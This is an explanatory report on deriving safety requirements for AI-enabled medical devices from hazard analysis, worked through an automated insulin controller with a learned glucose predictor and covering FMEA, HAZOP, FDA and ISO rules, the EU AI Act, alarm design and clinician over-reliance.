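# Eliciting Safety Requirements for AI Systems from Hazard Analysis

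## What is a safety requirement, and how does it come from a hazard?

A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what a system must or must not do to remove or control a hazard. Engineers have written such statements for decades for aircraft, railway signals and medical devices. They identify the ways the machine could hurt someone, work out how each could happen, and write down what must be true of the machine to prevent it. Many of these machines now contain a component that learned its behaviour from data, which makes the last step much harder.

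*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes the usual order. Engineers first identify hazards and their causes, then judge how likely and how severe the consequences are, then choose safeguards. They specify the safety requirements, and how to test each safeguard, only after these steps, so each requirement should be traceable to a hazard. Design, checking and monitoring in use come later.

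### The insulin controller

An automated insulin controller is a convenient example because it is quick to describe and a mistake in it can kill the user. In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas stops producing insulin, the hormone most cells need to take up glucose from the blood, so the person has to get insulin from an outside source. Too little insulin lets glucose build up in the blood, and too much makes it fall. *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*, a survey by Kushner, Bequette and colleagues, gives the usual target as 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

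The controller in this example has four parts:

1. A glucose sensor under the skin takes a reading every few minutes.
2. A learned glucose predictor takes the recent readings and doses and forecasts where glucose is heading.
3. A dosing controller turns the forecast into an amount of insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), defines this part as a device that calculates drug doses from inputs such as glucose and commands a connected pump to deliver them.
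4. A pump delivers the insulin under the skin, glucose responds, and the sensor picks up the response.

The predictor is there because insulin acts slowly. Kushner and colleagues report that insulin takes about 75 minutes to reach its peak effect and stays in the body for three to five hours. They compare the problem to driving a car with a sticky accelerator and no brake. The pump can add insulin but cannot remove it. If a controller responded to each rise in glucose with a proportionate dose, the insulin would keep lowering glucose long after the rise had passed.

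Artificial pancreas devices are now an ordinary part of diabetes care. In 2016, Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues wrote in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* that none was on the market. The American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards no longer recommend any treatment prerequisites for starting on one, according to a notice from the American College of Physicians, *ADA's Standards of Care for 2026 released* (2025).

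The learned predictor makes this example closer to GlucOS, a research system that lets a deep neural network drive the pump, than to what most patients wear. The hazards are the same for both. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024), in *GlucOS*, found that existing systems learned some settings from data with older statistical methods such as linear regression, but that none used a deep neural network, because a bad dose from an opaque model could be lethal. They report on one person who used their system for six months and on 21 simulated patients, which is enough to show that the design runs but far too little to show how often it fails.

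### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is injury or damage to people, including psychological damage, or to property or the environment. This definition closely follows the wording of ISO's standard *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025. Psychological damage matters much more for a chatbot than for a pump.

Two definitions of hazard are in use. ISO defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". By that definition insulin itself is a hazard, but a designer can't forbid it because the device has to contain it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard more narrowly, as a system state or set of conditions that leads to an accident under worst-case surrounding conditions. The narrower sense is more useful here, so in this report a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some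 circumstances.

For the insulin controller, one such state is having more active insulin in the body than is safe at the user's glucose level. Whether this causes harm depends on factors outside the device. A user who is awake and notices the symptoms can drink some juice and come to little harm, but a user who is asleep may have a seizure. The designer cannot control those factors, but can write requirements to prevent the unsafe state.

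Risk is the severity of a harm combined with how likely it is. Hazard analysis is a structured procedure for finding hazards, their causes and their consequences; FMEA, HAZOP and STPA are well-known versions. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), quoted in an Eclipse Foundation glossary, advises keeping components and causes out of the list of harms. For example, the list should include "the user has a seizure" rather than "the sensor fails and the user has a seizure", because anyone who starts from the second will look only at sensors.

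### Harm within hours and harm over years

When the user's glucose falls below 70 mg/dL, they have hypoglycaemia, and the brain begins to run short of glucose. Venugopalan and colleagues put a second, more serious level at 54 mg/dL, and list impaired consciousness and seizure among the dangers of low glucose. They write that too much insulin can kill within hours. Overdosing is therefore an immediate hazard, which means its harm follows within minutes, hours or days of a single event.

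Glucose that stays above 180 mg/dL harms the blood vessels, and over years this leads to kidney disease, nerve damage, blindness, heart attack and stroke. A user whose glucose is 210 mg/dL this afternoon may notice nothing, and a single afternoon at that level doesn't cause the damage. Mild, persistent underdosing is therefore a slow-acting hazard, meaning its harm builds up over months or years of exposure, often with no single event that looks like a failure. Latency is the time between the start of exposure and the appearance of harm. It is hours for the overdose and years for kidney disease.

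The contrast is imperfect because very high glucose can also be an emergency. When insulin is nearly absent, cells can't use the glucose in the blood, so the body burns fat instead. This releases ketones, which make the blood acidic. The condition is called ketoacidosis, and untreated it can disturb the heart and kill. Venugopalan and colleagues give the time scale as days. So a kinked tube that stops all insulin creates an immediate hazard, while a controller that always doses slightly too little creates a slow-acting one, although both show up on the sensor as high glucose. They differ in how severe the insulin shortage is and how long it lasts.

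Reducing one of the two kinds of hazard tends to increase the other, because the same insulin dose affects both. Blauw and colleagues note that patients typically prefer to keep their glucose slightly high to avoid lows, especially before the night. A controller designed to hold back insulin whenever the right dose was uncertain would have a similar effect: patients would have fewer seizures but more exposure to high glucose.

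### One chain, from the harm to the hazard log

Suppose the harm is a seizure during sleep. The hazard behind it is the one described above, more active insulin than is safe for the user's glucose level. This hazard has many causes, and each must be addressed separately. One cause is a lost signal. The sensor sends its readings by radio, and Blauw and colleagues point out that radio waves travel badly through water, so a user who rolls over can block the signal with their own body. If the last reading received was high, and the controller keeps dosing for it while the user's actual glucose falls, the hazard is present.

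The requirement has to interrupt this path. Blauw and colleagues recommend that after 10 to 20 minutes without readings the system should move to a safe fallback, such as the patient's own basal rate, which is the low, steady flow of insulin that a pump gives between meals. The Omnipod 5 insulin system does this, according to the file that Innolitics reproduces. After 20 minutes without sensor data, it gives the user no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin until a valid reading arrives. This behavior can be written as a requirement, "If the controller has received no valid glucose value for 20 minutes, it must not deliver more than the preprogrammed basal rate until it receives one." The requirement contains a condition, a time and a limit, and two people watching the pump would agree on whether it had complied.

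For the test, engineers deliberately cut the signal at difficult moments, such as just after a large meal dose, and measure what the pump delivers. FDA requires manufacturers to show, with test results of this sort, that the controller handles and logs critical events properly during and after a loss of communication.

Some risk remains even if the controller passes every time. It may have delivered a large dose a minute before the signal dropped, and that insulin will keep working for hours. The preprogrammed rate may itself be too high on a night after hard exercise. The fallback also adds a small hazard, because a pump that gives only basal insulin cannot correct high glucose, which can drift upwards during a long loss of signal. ISO requires the manufacturer to set objective criteria for judging whether these risks are acceptable, but lets the manufacturer decide the acceptable level.

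The hazard log is the maintained record that links each hazard to its requirements, tests and remaining risk, and the whole chain goes into it as one entry. FDA requires much the same thing, called a traceability analysis, which must show that the design adequately controls every hazard and that the manufacturer has validated every control in the final device. If users complain about the fallback and a developer proposes raising the 20 minutes to 40, the log shows which seizure the number was meant to prevent and which test the developer has to rerun.

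### Why good average accuracy does not meet a safety requirement

A performance target states how well a system should do overall. For glucose sensors the common one is the mean absolute relative difference, or MARD. For *n* sensor readings *s* and the true blood values *g* that go with them,

MARD = (1/*n*) × Σ |*s* − *g*| / *g*.

Blauw and colleagues recommend a MARD of 15% or less and regard values around 12% as acceptable for automated dosing. They also warn that occasional large errors are a problem for safe control and that sensors are less accurate during hypoglycaemia than at normal or high glucose.

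A hypothetical day shows how both can be true. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 readings a day. Suppose 285 are off by 10%, and the other three, taken in a row, show 200 mg/dL when the user's glucose is really 60. Those three are each off by 233%, but the average error for the day is 12.3%, comfortably within the recommended limit. During those 15 minutes, the false readings could lead the controller to add insulin when the user already has too much.

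FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets separate accuracy requirements for different glucose levels, so that good readings in the normal range cannot make up for bad ones in the low range. When the sensor shows less than 70 mg/dL, for example, more than 85% of readings must fall within 15 mg/dL of the true value and more than 98% within 40 mg/dL, and the manufacturer must show this with 95% confidence. The classification also sets two rules that allow no exceptions. When the sensor shows more than 180 mg/dL, no matching blood value may be below 70, and when the sensor shows less than 70, none may be above 180.

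The three bad readings in the made-up day break the first of these two rules, however good the other readings are. A safety requirement does not have to be absolute, and the 98% rule is an example of one that isn't. A safety requirement differs from a target because it starts from a hazard and applies in the state where that hazard arises. The manufacturer checks even the absolute rules against the paired readings of a clinical study, so a pass shows only that no pair in the study broke the rule.

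### Where a learned component breaks the chain

A programmer can implement the 20-minute rule as a timer, and a colleague can check it by reading the code. Now suppose the predictor forecasts 190 mg/dL when the user is on the way to 60. The obvious requirement seems to be that the predictor must not forecast high glucose when low glucose is coming. But no single line of code satisfies this requirement, because the predictor's behaviour came from training on past readings.

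According to the National Academies, the data specify how a learned component should function, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Engineers have to assume that inputs similar to the examples should produce similar outputs. The same chapter describes how statistical learning achieves a low overall error by allowing more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones. For a user with decent control, severe lows are the rare cases, so a predictor trained for low average error could well be least accurate where the immediate hazard lies. The mix of cases can also change after release, as when a model trained on adults is used for a teenager, and FDA lists poorer performance in children as a separate risk.

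So it is harder to trace a hazard through its causes to a requirement, a design and a test. The analyst cannot list the causes of a bad forecast as they could for a lost signal, no particular part of the design corresponds to the requirement, and testing can only sample the inputs.

GlucOS avoids part of this problem by leaving the network unspecified and putting a checkable requirement on its output. A second, much simpler model calculates a dose from measured glucose and the insulin still active in the body, in 25 lines of formally verified code. Every five minutes, the software adds up how far the network's dosing has departed from the simple model's over the past three hours, and clamps the network's dose if the total exceeds a limit. Venugopalan and colleagues reason that all correct algorithms deliver the same amount of insulin over a long enough period and differ only in timing.

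The limit protects well against an overdose, provided that the sensor works within its error bounds, as the design assumes. It protects less well against the slow-acting hazard, because a network that dosed a little too low every day could stay inside the limit indefinitely and leave the user's glucose a little too high.

### Iterative development

Iterative development means building and releasing a system in repeated short cycles, each of which changes the previous version. Learned systems depend heavily on it. The National Academies argue that any system working in an open world will meet things that its training data did not contain, so they treat continued data collection, retraining and adjustment as a requirement. Insulin controllers also change after release. FDA requires a mechanism for updating the controller's software safely, and it cleared a further submission for the Omnipod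 5 algorithm on December 3, 2025, about six months after receiving it (FDA, 2025). GlucOS changes more often, relearning the settings of its simple dosing model every week from three weeks of data. Every such change goes into the hazard log, because test results apply only to the version that the engineers tested, and retraining the predictor produces a new version.

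## What do manufacturers, regulators and users each ask for?

Engineers can only log a hazard that someone knows about. The insulin controller's manufacturer knows how its parts fail, and the wearer knows what it is like to eat, sleep and exercise with it. Clinicians see many patients over many years, and the regulator receives failure reports about every company's products. In requirements elicitation, engineers collect this knowledge through interviews, workshops, complaints, incident reports, standards and official guidance. No source is complete, and mild underdosing over years is easy to miss in nearly all of them.

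### Manufacturers and their failure reports

A company that has built a pump knows about failures that an outsider wouldn't think to ask about. Blauw and colleagues, some of whom worked for companies in the field, drew on their experience of developing artificial pancreas systems for their 2016 review. They warn, for example, that if the radio and the pump both draw a lot of power at once, the device may skip a task or shut down. Some systems also have a second pump for glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. A user who swapped the two cartridges would get insulin when they needed glucagon. Blauw and colleagues therefore want pump chambers that cannot accept the wrong cartridge, and different connectors on the two tubes.

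After release, a manufacturer learns about problems mainly from complaints and adverse event reports. Manufacturers, doctors and patients send adverse event reports to the regulator when a device may have malfunctioned or contributed to an injury or death. Chen, Lawford and colleagues report in *Insulin Pump Software Certification* that FDA received nearly 17,000 of these reports about insulin pumps between October 2006 and September 2009. Of the 310 reports of deaths, 41 involved blood sugar that was too high or too low.

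Many of these reports lack the information an engineer would need. An Associated Press analysis of FDA data found that the pump manufacturer Medtronic had left the device problem code out of almost all of its more than 150,000 reports of deaths or injuries related to insulin pumps (Medical Xpress, 2018). Without the code, an engineer has to guess from the description whether the tube was blocked, the software was wrong or the user made a mistake.

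It is also hard to compare manufacturers. In *Themes, Rates, and Risk of Adverse Events of the Artificial Pancreas*, 97 of 101 reports concerned Medtronic's device and only one concerned Tandem's, although estimated sales were 350,000 for Medtronic and 200,000 for Tandem. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in safety, but *Insulin pump-associated adverse events*, which studied the narratives in such reports, cautions that manufacturers differ in how much they report and what kind of information they include. The most common clue to a cause in those narratives was trouble with the reservoir or cartridge, at only 9%.

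Event reporting has a more basic problem with slow-acting hazards, because each report must describe a specific event. If a controller slightly underdoses a user for ten years and the user then develops kidney disease, there is no particular day on which the device malfunctioned, and probably nobody files a report.

Recalls are an even narrower record. In *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2019) analysed 70 recalls of all kinds of infusion pumps from 2001 to 2017. Class I is the FDA's category for products that could predictably cause serious health problems or death. The researchers found that inaccurate dosing, whether too high or too low, was an important source of risk and that component failure was the main direct cause. An engineer who took requirements only from these cases would learn a lot about broken parts, but little about a pump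 that works as designed with settings that are slightly too cautious.

### The generic insulin pump hazard list

One remedy for thin reports is to pool knowledge about a whole class of device. FDA researchers did this in the Generic Infusion Pump project, which they began in response to extensive evidence of safety problems, according to the University of Pennsylvania, whose researchers took part. The project aimed to identify the hazards, causes and control measures common to all infusion pumps, whatever their hardware or features. FDA intended manufacturers to adapt the resulting models and use them to check their own pumps. *Generic Infusion Pump Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements Version 1.0* (2009) describes requirements elicitation and hazard analysis, a formal pump model built from the results, and a plan to generate tests for real pumps from that model.

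Zhang, Jones and Jetley published the insulin version in 2010. They compiled their list from manufacturers, pump users and clinicians, adverse event reports, and a workshop of the Diabetes Technology Society. As Gao and colleagues summarise it, they divided the hazardous situations into five categories. Plausible examples for the insulin controller would be:

- **Therapeutic:** the pump delivers too much or too little insulin.
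- **Energetic:** the battery overheats and burns the skin.
- **Chemical or biological:** bacteria get in where the tube enters the body.
- **Mechanical:** the case cracks and a sharp edge cuts the user.
- **Environmental:** another device's radio interferes with the pump.

The main strength of such a list is its mix of contributors. A user can describe a confusing screen that never appeared in an event report because it never led to an injury, and a manufacturer can describe a fault that it caught before release. In *A preliminary hazard analysis for the GIP number entry software*, Masci took the same approach to one small part of a pump, the software for entering numbers. He identified common design errors, proposed them as a basis for safety requirements, and noted that many also apply to ventilators and radiotherapy machines.

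The five categories sort hazards by type but not by how long the exposure lasts. A tenfold overdose and a 5% daily underdose would both go under "therapeutic", and an analyst could write down "too little insulin", think only of a blocked tube, and miss the small daily underdose.

For anyone building a learned controller, the 2010 list is a good start on the pump but offers little on the glucose predictor. It covers hazards common to all pumps, so it cannot include hazards from a feature that only some pumps have, such as the predictor. Chen and colleagues, who also worked with a generic insulin pump, left out automated dosing altogether, partly because developers had not yet made even the simpler pumps dependable enough.

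### The 2016 review, and what users want

Blauw and colleagues took most of their requirements from published research. They searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for articles covering type 1 diabetes, the artificial pancreas, and either safety or design. The search, last updated in March 2016, found 187 articles. They excluded 19 by title and 16 by abstract, read the rest, and dropped another 95 that added nothing relevant or had been superseded by newer reviews. They kept the remaining 57 and added 22 from reference lists and their own collections.

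The review's search terms included "equipment failure", "risk management" and "device approval", but none for complications of diabetes or long-term outcomes. This is a sensible way to find out how devices go wrong, but it made the review likely to cover faults more than years of slightly high glucose.

The review names overdosing and underdosing as the main hazards and examines the system component by component. Pressure on a glucose sensor can lower its readings for 15 to 30 minutes, mostly at night, so a user who lies on it may get too little insulin. Recalibrating an accurate sensor against a bad finger-prick reading can make it less accurate. Blauw and colleagues recommend taking a second or third finger-prick before recalibrating, and recalibrating only when the sensor and the finger-prick disagree by more than their normal error. They also recommend a second processor to monitor the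 main one, preferably from a different manufacturer so that the two are less likely to share a fault.

The review included no interviews with users, so its account of what they need comes from earlier studies and from developers. According to that account, users want a device that survives rain and sport, runs for several days on a battery, charges from a common adaptor and interrupts them as little as possible. They need to be able to pause it for at least 15 minutes, for example to wash or change a sensor. They also need to see at a glance whether automated dosing is on and, if they have to take over, how much insulin the device has already delivered.

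Some of these affect safety as well as convenience. A user who finds the device a nuisance will switch it off or leave it off, and each interruption raises the chance of both low and high glucose. Blauw and colleagues recommend usability studies, in which users try the device while developers watch for mistakes.

Users are less likely to mention a harm they can't feel. A severe low is frightening and memorable in a way that slightly high glucose is not. In its 2012 guidance on artificial pancreas systems, the FDA mentions patients who have purposely kept their average glucose high to avoid any lows. If an engineer asks such a patient what the controller must never do, the answer will probably be about lows. That is reasonable, but like the event reports, it pushes the requirements toward preventing lows.

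### Does the clinical safety rule cover long-term damage?

The most important clinical requirement in the review is that an artificial pancreas must not increase the incidence of severe hypoglycaemia, severe hyperglycaemia (very high glucose) or diabetic ketoacidosis. This matches FDA's 2012 guidance, where severe hypoglycaemia includes events such as a seizure or an episode of low glucose that requires someone else's help. All three harms come from immediate hazards, so the requirement, read literally, doesn't cover the damage that mild underdosing does over years.

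FDA's guidance addresses long-term damage through HbA1c, a blood test that estimates a person's average glucose over about 90 days. HbA1c is a surrogate measure, one that can be taken early and is known or assumed to predict a later harm. Good evidence supports this link. Chen and colleagues cite a large 1993 trial, which showed that keeping blood glucose lower slows the complications of diabetes.

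FDA gives manufacturers a good deal of choice in how they use the HbA1c test. A manufacturer can make HbA1c a main outcome of its pre-approval study, or use it after approval to show that average glucose has not risen. FDA also lists a rise in HbA1c beyond a pre-set amount among its examples of safety outcomes. But it accepts that, for some groups of patients, a manufacturer may propose that a benefit such as fewer episodes of low glucose offsets a rise in HbA1c.

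A controller could hold a user at 210 mg/dL all day, every day, and still look perfect on measures of time above 240 mg/dL, severe lows and ketoacidosis. FDA's examples of high-glucose outcomes mostly start at 240. HbA1c would reveal the problem, because the usual target of less than 7% corresponds to an average glucose below about 155 mg/dL. Time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between two chosen limits, would also reveal it if the upper limit were 180. FDA offers both measures as options, so whether the study finds the problem depends on which ones the manufacturer picks.

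The rule is also relative, because FDA recommends comparing the new device with a pump and sensor that the patient manages. If patients in the comparison group also average 210, the controller has caused no increase, and even HbA1c would not differ between the groups. The new device has still left its users exposed to a hazard it could have reduced.

There is a practical argument for the narrow rule. FDA wants studies long enough to cover several sensor changes and any change in patients' needs, which in practice means weeks or months. A manufacturer could not show in that time that its device doesn't cause kidney disease. This is a good reason to leave complications out of the rule, but it doesn't explain why HbA1c should be optional, since a three-month study is long enough to measure it.

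Even the three severe events are hard to rule out in a study of ordinary size. Suppose 100 people wear the controller for three months, a total of 25 person-years, and nobody has a severe low. A common rule of thumb divides 3 by the exposure to get an upper limit on the true rate with 95% confidence, here 0.12 events per person-year. The study would therefore be compatible with one severe low per user about every eight years.

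### What regulators ask for now

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, applies in practice in both Europe and the United States. It requires manufacturers to identify the hazards of their devices, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work. Blauw and colleagues add that manufacturers must keep this work up to date for as long as the product exists. The standard sets out a process but does not list insulin hazards, so a manufacturer can follow every step and still overlook mild underdosing.

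Regulators have also disagreed about when a manufacturer may stop reducing a risk. Chen and colleagues report that the 2007 edition of ISO 14971 included the idea of reducing risks "as low as reasonably practicable", while the EU directive of the time required manufacturers to reduce them "as far as possible", regardless of economic considerations. The difference could decide whether a controller has one glucose sensor or two. A second sensor can catch large errors in the first, but it costs money, and the manufacturer could take that cost into account only under the ISO wording. Newer versions have replaced both texts.

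### FDA's expectations before approval

FDA's 2012 guidance is more specific about testing. FDA wants the first studies to be done in a hospital, where a medical team can step in. Later studies can move to a hotel or a diabetes camp, and the main study should take place at home with the finished device. FDA still maintains the guidance, and in 2023 it attached a notice about newer software documentation rules.

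The manufacturer should test how the controller handles bad sensor data. FDA lists readings that are falsely high or falsely low, readings that show glucose rising when it is falling, and a sensor that stops altogether. It suggests typing false values into the system and trying each error at both low and high glucose. These are good tests for immediate hazards because the consequences of a false reading appear during the study.

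For the first studies of a new system, the FDA recommends adults who have used a pump for more than six months, will prick a finger at least four times a day and will wear the device at least six days a week. This protects the volunteers, who can cope better with a fault. But the early results then come from unusually careful users, and a controller that is safe with them may be less safe with someone who forgets to enter meals and ignores alarms.

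FDA has been less clear about how much evidence is enough. Chen and colleagues complained in 2013 that the agency gave very little definitive guidance on what would convince it, and that different members of staff might have different lists of essentials. For example, a manufacturer might not know whether it had to state the smallest air bubble its pump could detect and prove that no bubble above some size would reach the user. By then FDA had begun to recommend an assurance case, a structured argument that a device is safe, with evidence for each claim. But Chen and colleagues pointed out that FDA did not explicitly require the argument to cover every hazard the manufacturer had identified.

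For devices with a learned component, the main document is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which was still a non-binding draft in July 2026. In it, FDA recommends what documentation a manufacturer should submit and supports managing the device throughout its life, from design to maintenance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers changes a manufacturer plans in advance, is final.

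### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will add duties for providers of high-risk AI systems. Article 9 requires them to manage risk throughout the system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and test the system against metrics set beforehand. Article 72 requires them to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after release, and Article 9 requires them to use that data when they re-evaluate the risks.

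These duties suit slow-acting hazards better than approval studies do, because evidence that takes years to appear can still change the requirements. But the two articles let the provider choose which outcomes to follow, so a provider that tracked severe lows closely and never looked at HbA1c could still have a monitoring plan. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues) also relays criticism that the Act does not properly consider how AI systems change or how complex their life cycle is.

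The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). The later date is for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, so it more likely applies to an insulin controller.

### More alarms or fewer

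Different sources sometimes ask for incompatible things, as they do with alarms. An engineer working through a list of faults will want an alarm for nearly every one. Blauw and colleagues call for alarms when a sensor becomes inaccurate or fails, when the connection drops, when insulin does not get through, when automated dosing stops and when the user needs to eat something. But users want to sleep through the night and get through a meeting without being interrupted by alarms.

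More alarms do not necessarily make the user safer. The infusion pump problems that FDA describes include warnings that appear so often that users come to ignore them. An unnecessary alarm at 2 a.m. therefore disrupts the user's sleep and makes them less likely to get up for the next one.

Blauw and colleagues resolve the conflict by allowing only important alarms that require the user to do something. If the system can correct a high or low glucose value by itself, it should stay quiet. The alarms that remain should use several channels, such as sound, vibration and text, and developers should test whether people notice and understand each one. Here is how the rule might work for the insulin controller:

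| Situation | What the controller can do | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose is 190 mg/dL and rising after a meal | Give more insulin | No |
| Glucose is 62 mg/dL and falling, and the pump has already stopped | Nothing more, because it cannot remove insulin | Yes: eat something sugary |
| One sensor reading is missing | Wait for the next one | No |
| No readings for 20 minutes | Return to the basal rate | Yes: check the sensor |
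| The pump is delivering insulin but glucose does not respond | Nothing about a leak or loose tube | Yes: check the tube |
| Glucose has averaged 190 mg/dL for a month | Keep correcting each rise | No |

The rule works well for the first five rows. In the last row, the controller treats each rise as manageable, so the user never learns of the pattern. An alarm would be the wrong way to report it, because a monthly average is no reason to wake someone. But if the designers remove the alarm without adding a substitute, such as a summary for the user's clinic, they resolve the conflict by leaving the slow-acting hazard unaddressed.

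Blauw and colleagues also think that a manufacturer should ideally not count alarms to relatives or clinicians as a safety measure, because the message may arrive late or not at all. The device should be safe without a remote alarm, although a parent may be very glad to have one for a child.

### Clinicians, over-reliance and loss of skill

Clinicians can catch mistakes in requirements that engineers have taken from the literature. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) drew up ten detailed requirements for a learned insulin controller from research on diabetes treatment. One is that glucose must always stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL, which would prevent both overdosing and underdosing, but no existing controller can achieve it. Another has the controller give additional insulin while glucose is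 below its target, which, taken literally, describes the overdose hazard. This is presumably a wording error, and a diabetes nurse would spot it at once. Bagheri and colleagues assume that domain experts and medical professionals have already examined the controller's requirements, and do not discuss them further.

The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements*, part of its practical guidance for healthcare, describes how engineers can involve clinicians. Engineers ask them for requirements through interviews or simulations, build a prototype, and then ask how far it meets those requirements. The guidance presents this as one method among several and warns against relying on it alone. Its example is an autonomous infusion pump in intensive care, where the operator is a trained member of staff.

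Some of the resulting requirements concern hazards that no pump fault would reveal. Staff may come to rely too much on the AI, so they need training in core clinical skills and in the system's limitations. They also need to keep using those skills, because they will have to take over when the system fails. A nurse who has not adjusted an infusion by hand for two years may be slower and less accurate when the pump stops. This loss of skill is itself a hazard, which develops slowly but may harm a patient within minutes of a failure.

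Other requirements are about control. Clinicians feel responsible for their patients and want to be able to override the system. They need feedback and alerts that show what it is doing without overwhelming them. They also have to trust the AI enough to benefit from it, so the University of York recommends introducing it gradually, in low-risk areas first. Months of good performance in those areas build trust, but they also encourage over-reliance, because staff come to believe they can stop checking the system.

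An override is less useful if the person who has to use it is out of practice. Ryan and colleagues describe another problem, which they call a liability sink. A clinician may take the blame for following a bad recommendation from an AI system or ignoring a good one, even though they did not create the system and may not understand it well enough to prevent the harm. A hospital that writes "the clinician can always override" into its safety case may therefore have moved responsibility to the clinician without reducing the risk.

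The York requirements also need more work before anyone can test them. "Clinicians need to maintain core clinical skills" specifies no level of skill, no interval and no way of checking, unlike the 20-minute rule for lost sensor signals. A testable version might require every nurse on the unit to take over a simulated infusion every six months and return it to a safe rate within five minutes. Both figures are invented and would need to be justified. Such a requirement also falls on the hospital, so the manufacturer cannot meet it by changing the pump.

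Much the same applies to an insulin controller used at home, where the patient is the operator. A patient who has let the device calculate their doses for years may no longer be confident doing it themselves when a sensor fails. The delivery history that Blauw and colleagues want on the screen would show how much insulin they have already had, but they would still need to remember how to work out the next dose.

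## How does a hazard analysis produce requirements?

Engineers use interviews, complaints and recall records to learn about hazards that somebody has already noticed. Hazard analysis is a way to look for the rest before they hurt anyone. A team breaks a description of the system into pieces and asks the same short list of questions about each one. When an answer describes something that could lead to harm, the team adds a row to a table, then writes a requirement to prevent it or limit the damage.

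FMEA, HAZOP and STPA divide the system in different ways. In FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), the team asks how each component could fail. In HAZOP (hazard and operability study), the team asks how each flow or signal could deviate from what the designers intended. In STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), the team asks when each command from one part of the system to another would be unsafe.

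We can compare the three by following one slow-acting hazard through each. Suppose the insulin controller's learned predictor forecasts glucose about 20 mg/dL lower than the value that follows, day and night, even though the sensor is accurate. The dosing controller steers the forecast towards 140 mg/dL, so the user's real glucose settles at an average of about 160. This is above the average of 155 that corresponds to the usual HbA1c target, but nothing has broken, no single dose is unsafe and the user feels fine. If this continues for years, it will needlessly raise the user's risk of kidney and eye disease.

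### FMEA: how could each part fail?

An FMEA starts from a parts list. For each part, the team writes down its function and the ways it could fail, called failure modes. The team then traces the effect of each failure on the next part and finally on the user, lists possible causes, and decides what will detect or contain the failure. Most teams also score the failure modes to decide which to address first. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) places a scored version of FMEA in the later stages of development, when there is a detailed design to analyze.

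The infusion set, which is the tube and catheter between the pump and the skin, shows how the method works. Users commonly replace it every three days, but it can fail sooner. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* lists dislodged catheters, leaks and mechanical failure among the reasons. Part of an FMEA for the whole controller might look like this:

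| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the user | Possible cause | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Repeats its last reading | Overdose if real glucose has fallen | Electronic fault | Treat a frozen reading as missing |
| Predictor | Produces no forecast | No automatic dosing | Software crash | Return to the basal rate |
| Predictor | Forecasts 190 mg/dL when glucose is heading for 60 | Overdose within hours | Inputs unlike the training data | Dose limit that does not depend on the predictor |
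| Dosing controller | Sends the same dose twice | Overdose | Lost confirmation from the pump | Pump ignores repeats |
| Infusion set | Catheter comes out of the skin | No insulin, then ketoacidosis | A tug on the tube | Alarm when glucose does not respond to insulin |

The repeated dose leads directly to a requirement. The pump confirms each command by radio, and if the confirmation gets lost, the controller may send the command again, as if the pump had never received it. So the team writes, "The pump must deliver the dose for each command at most once, however many times it receives the command." Engineers can test this by blocking the confirmations and measuring what comes out of the pump.

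An FMEA can catch the low forecasts if somebody enters "forecasts consistently low" as a failure mode of the predictor. Nobody may do so if the predictor meets its accuracy target, because it then hasn't failed. An error of 20 mg/dL at a true value of 160 is 12.5%, which would pass if the manufacturer applied the sensor limit of 15% to the predictor. MARD, the usual accuracy measure, also ignores the direction of an error. A predictor that is always 12.5% low gets the same score as one that is 12.5% high half the time and 12.5% low the other half, although the second predictor's errors largely cancel out.

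Even if the row gets into the table, the team may stop tracing its effect too early. "Glucose slightly high until the next correction" correctly describes one afternoon and sounds harmless. The team also has to consider what happens if every afternoon is like that.

FMEA does better with slow problems when a part visibly deteriorates. The infusion set study also lists lipohypertrophy, a thickening of the fatty tissue under the skin where a user repeatedly inserts the catheter. It develops gradually and can reduce the effect of the insulin, but an analyst can readily identify it when going through the infusion site's failure modes.

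More generally, Leveson and Thomas point out that analysing parts separately works only if each part behaves the same alone as in the whole system and there are no feedback loops. The insulin controller is a feedback loop. When engineers check the predictor against recorded data, its forecasts cannot change the recorded glucose values. In the device, a low forecast leads to a smaller dose, which raises the glucose values the predictor receives next.

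### HAZOP: how could each flow deviate?

Engineers developed HAZOP for chemical plants, where the flows were liquids and gases. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues) describes four steps. First, the organisers set the scope and assemble a team of experts. The team then draws the system as elements with flows between them, looks for possible deviations, and records the hazards, causes and mitigations for each deviation.

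The team finds deviations by combining each flow with a list of guide words. "More" combined with temperature means the temperature is too high, and "reverse" with flow means the product runs backwards. Guiochet's list, adapted from the international HAZOP standard, also includes "no", "less", "as well as", "part of", "other than", "early", "late", "before" and "after".

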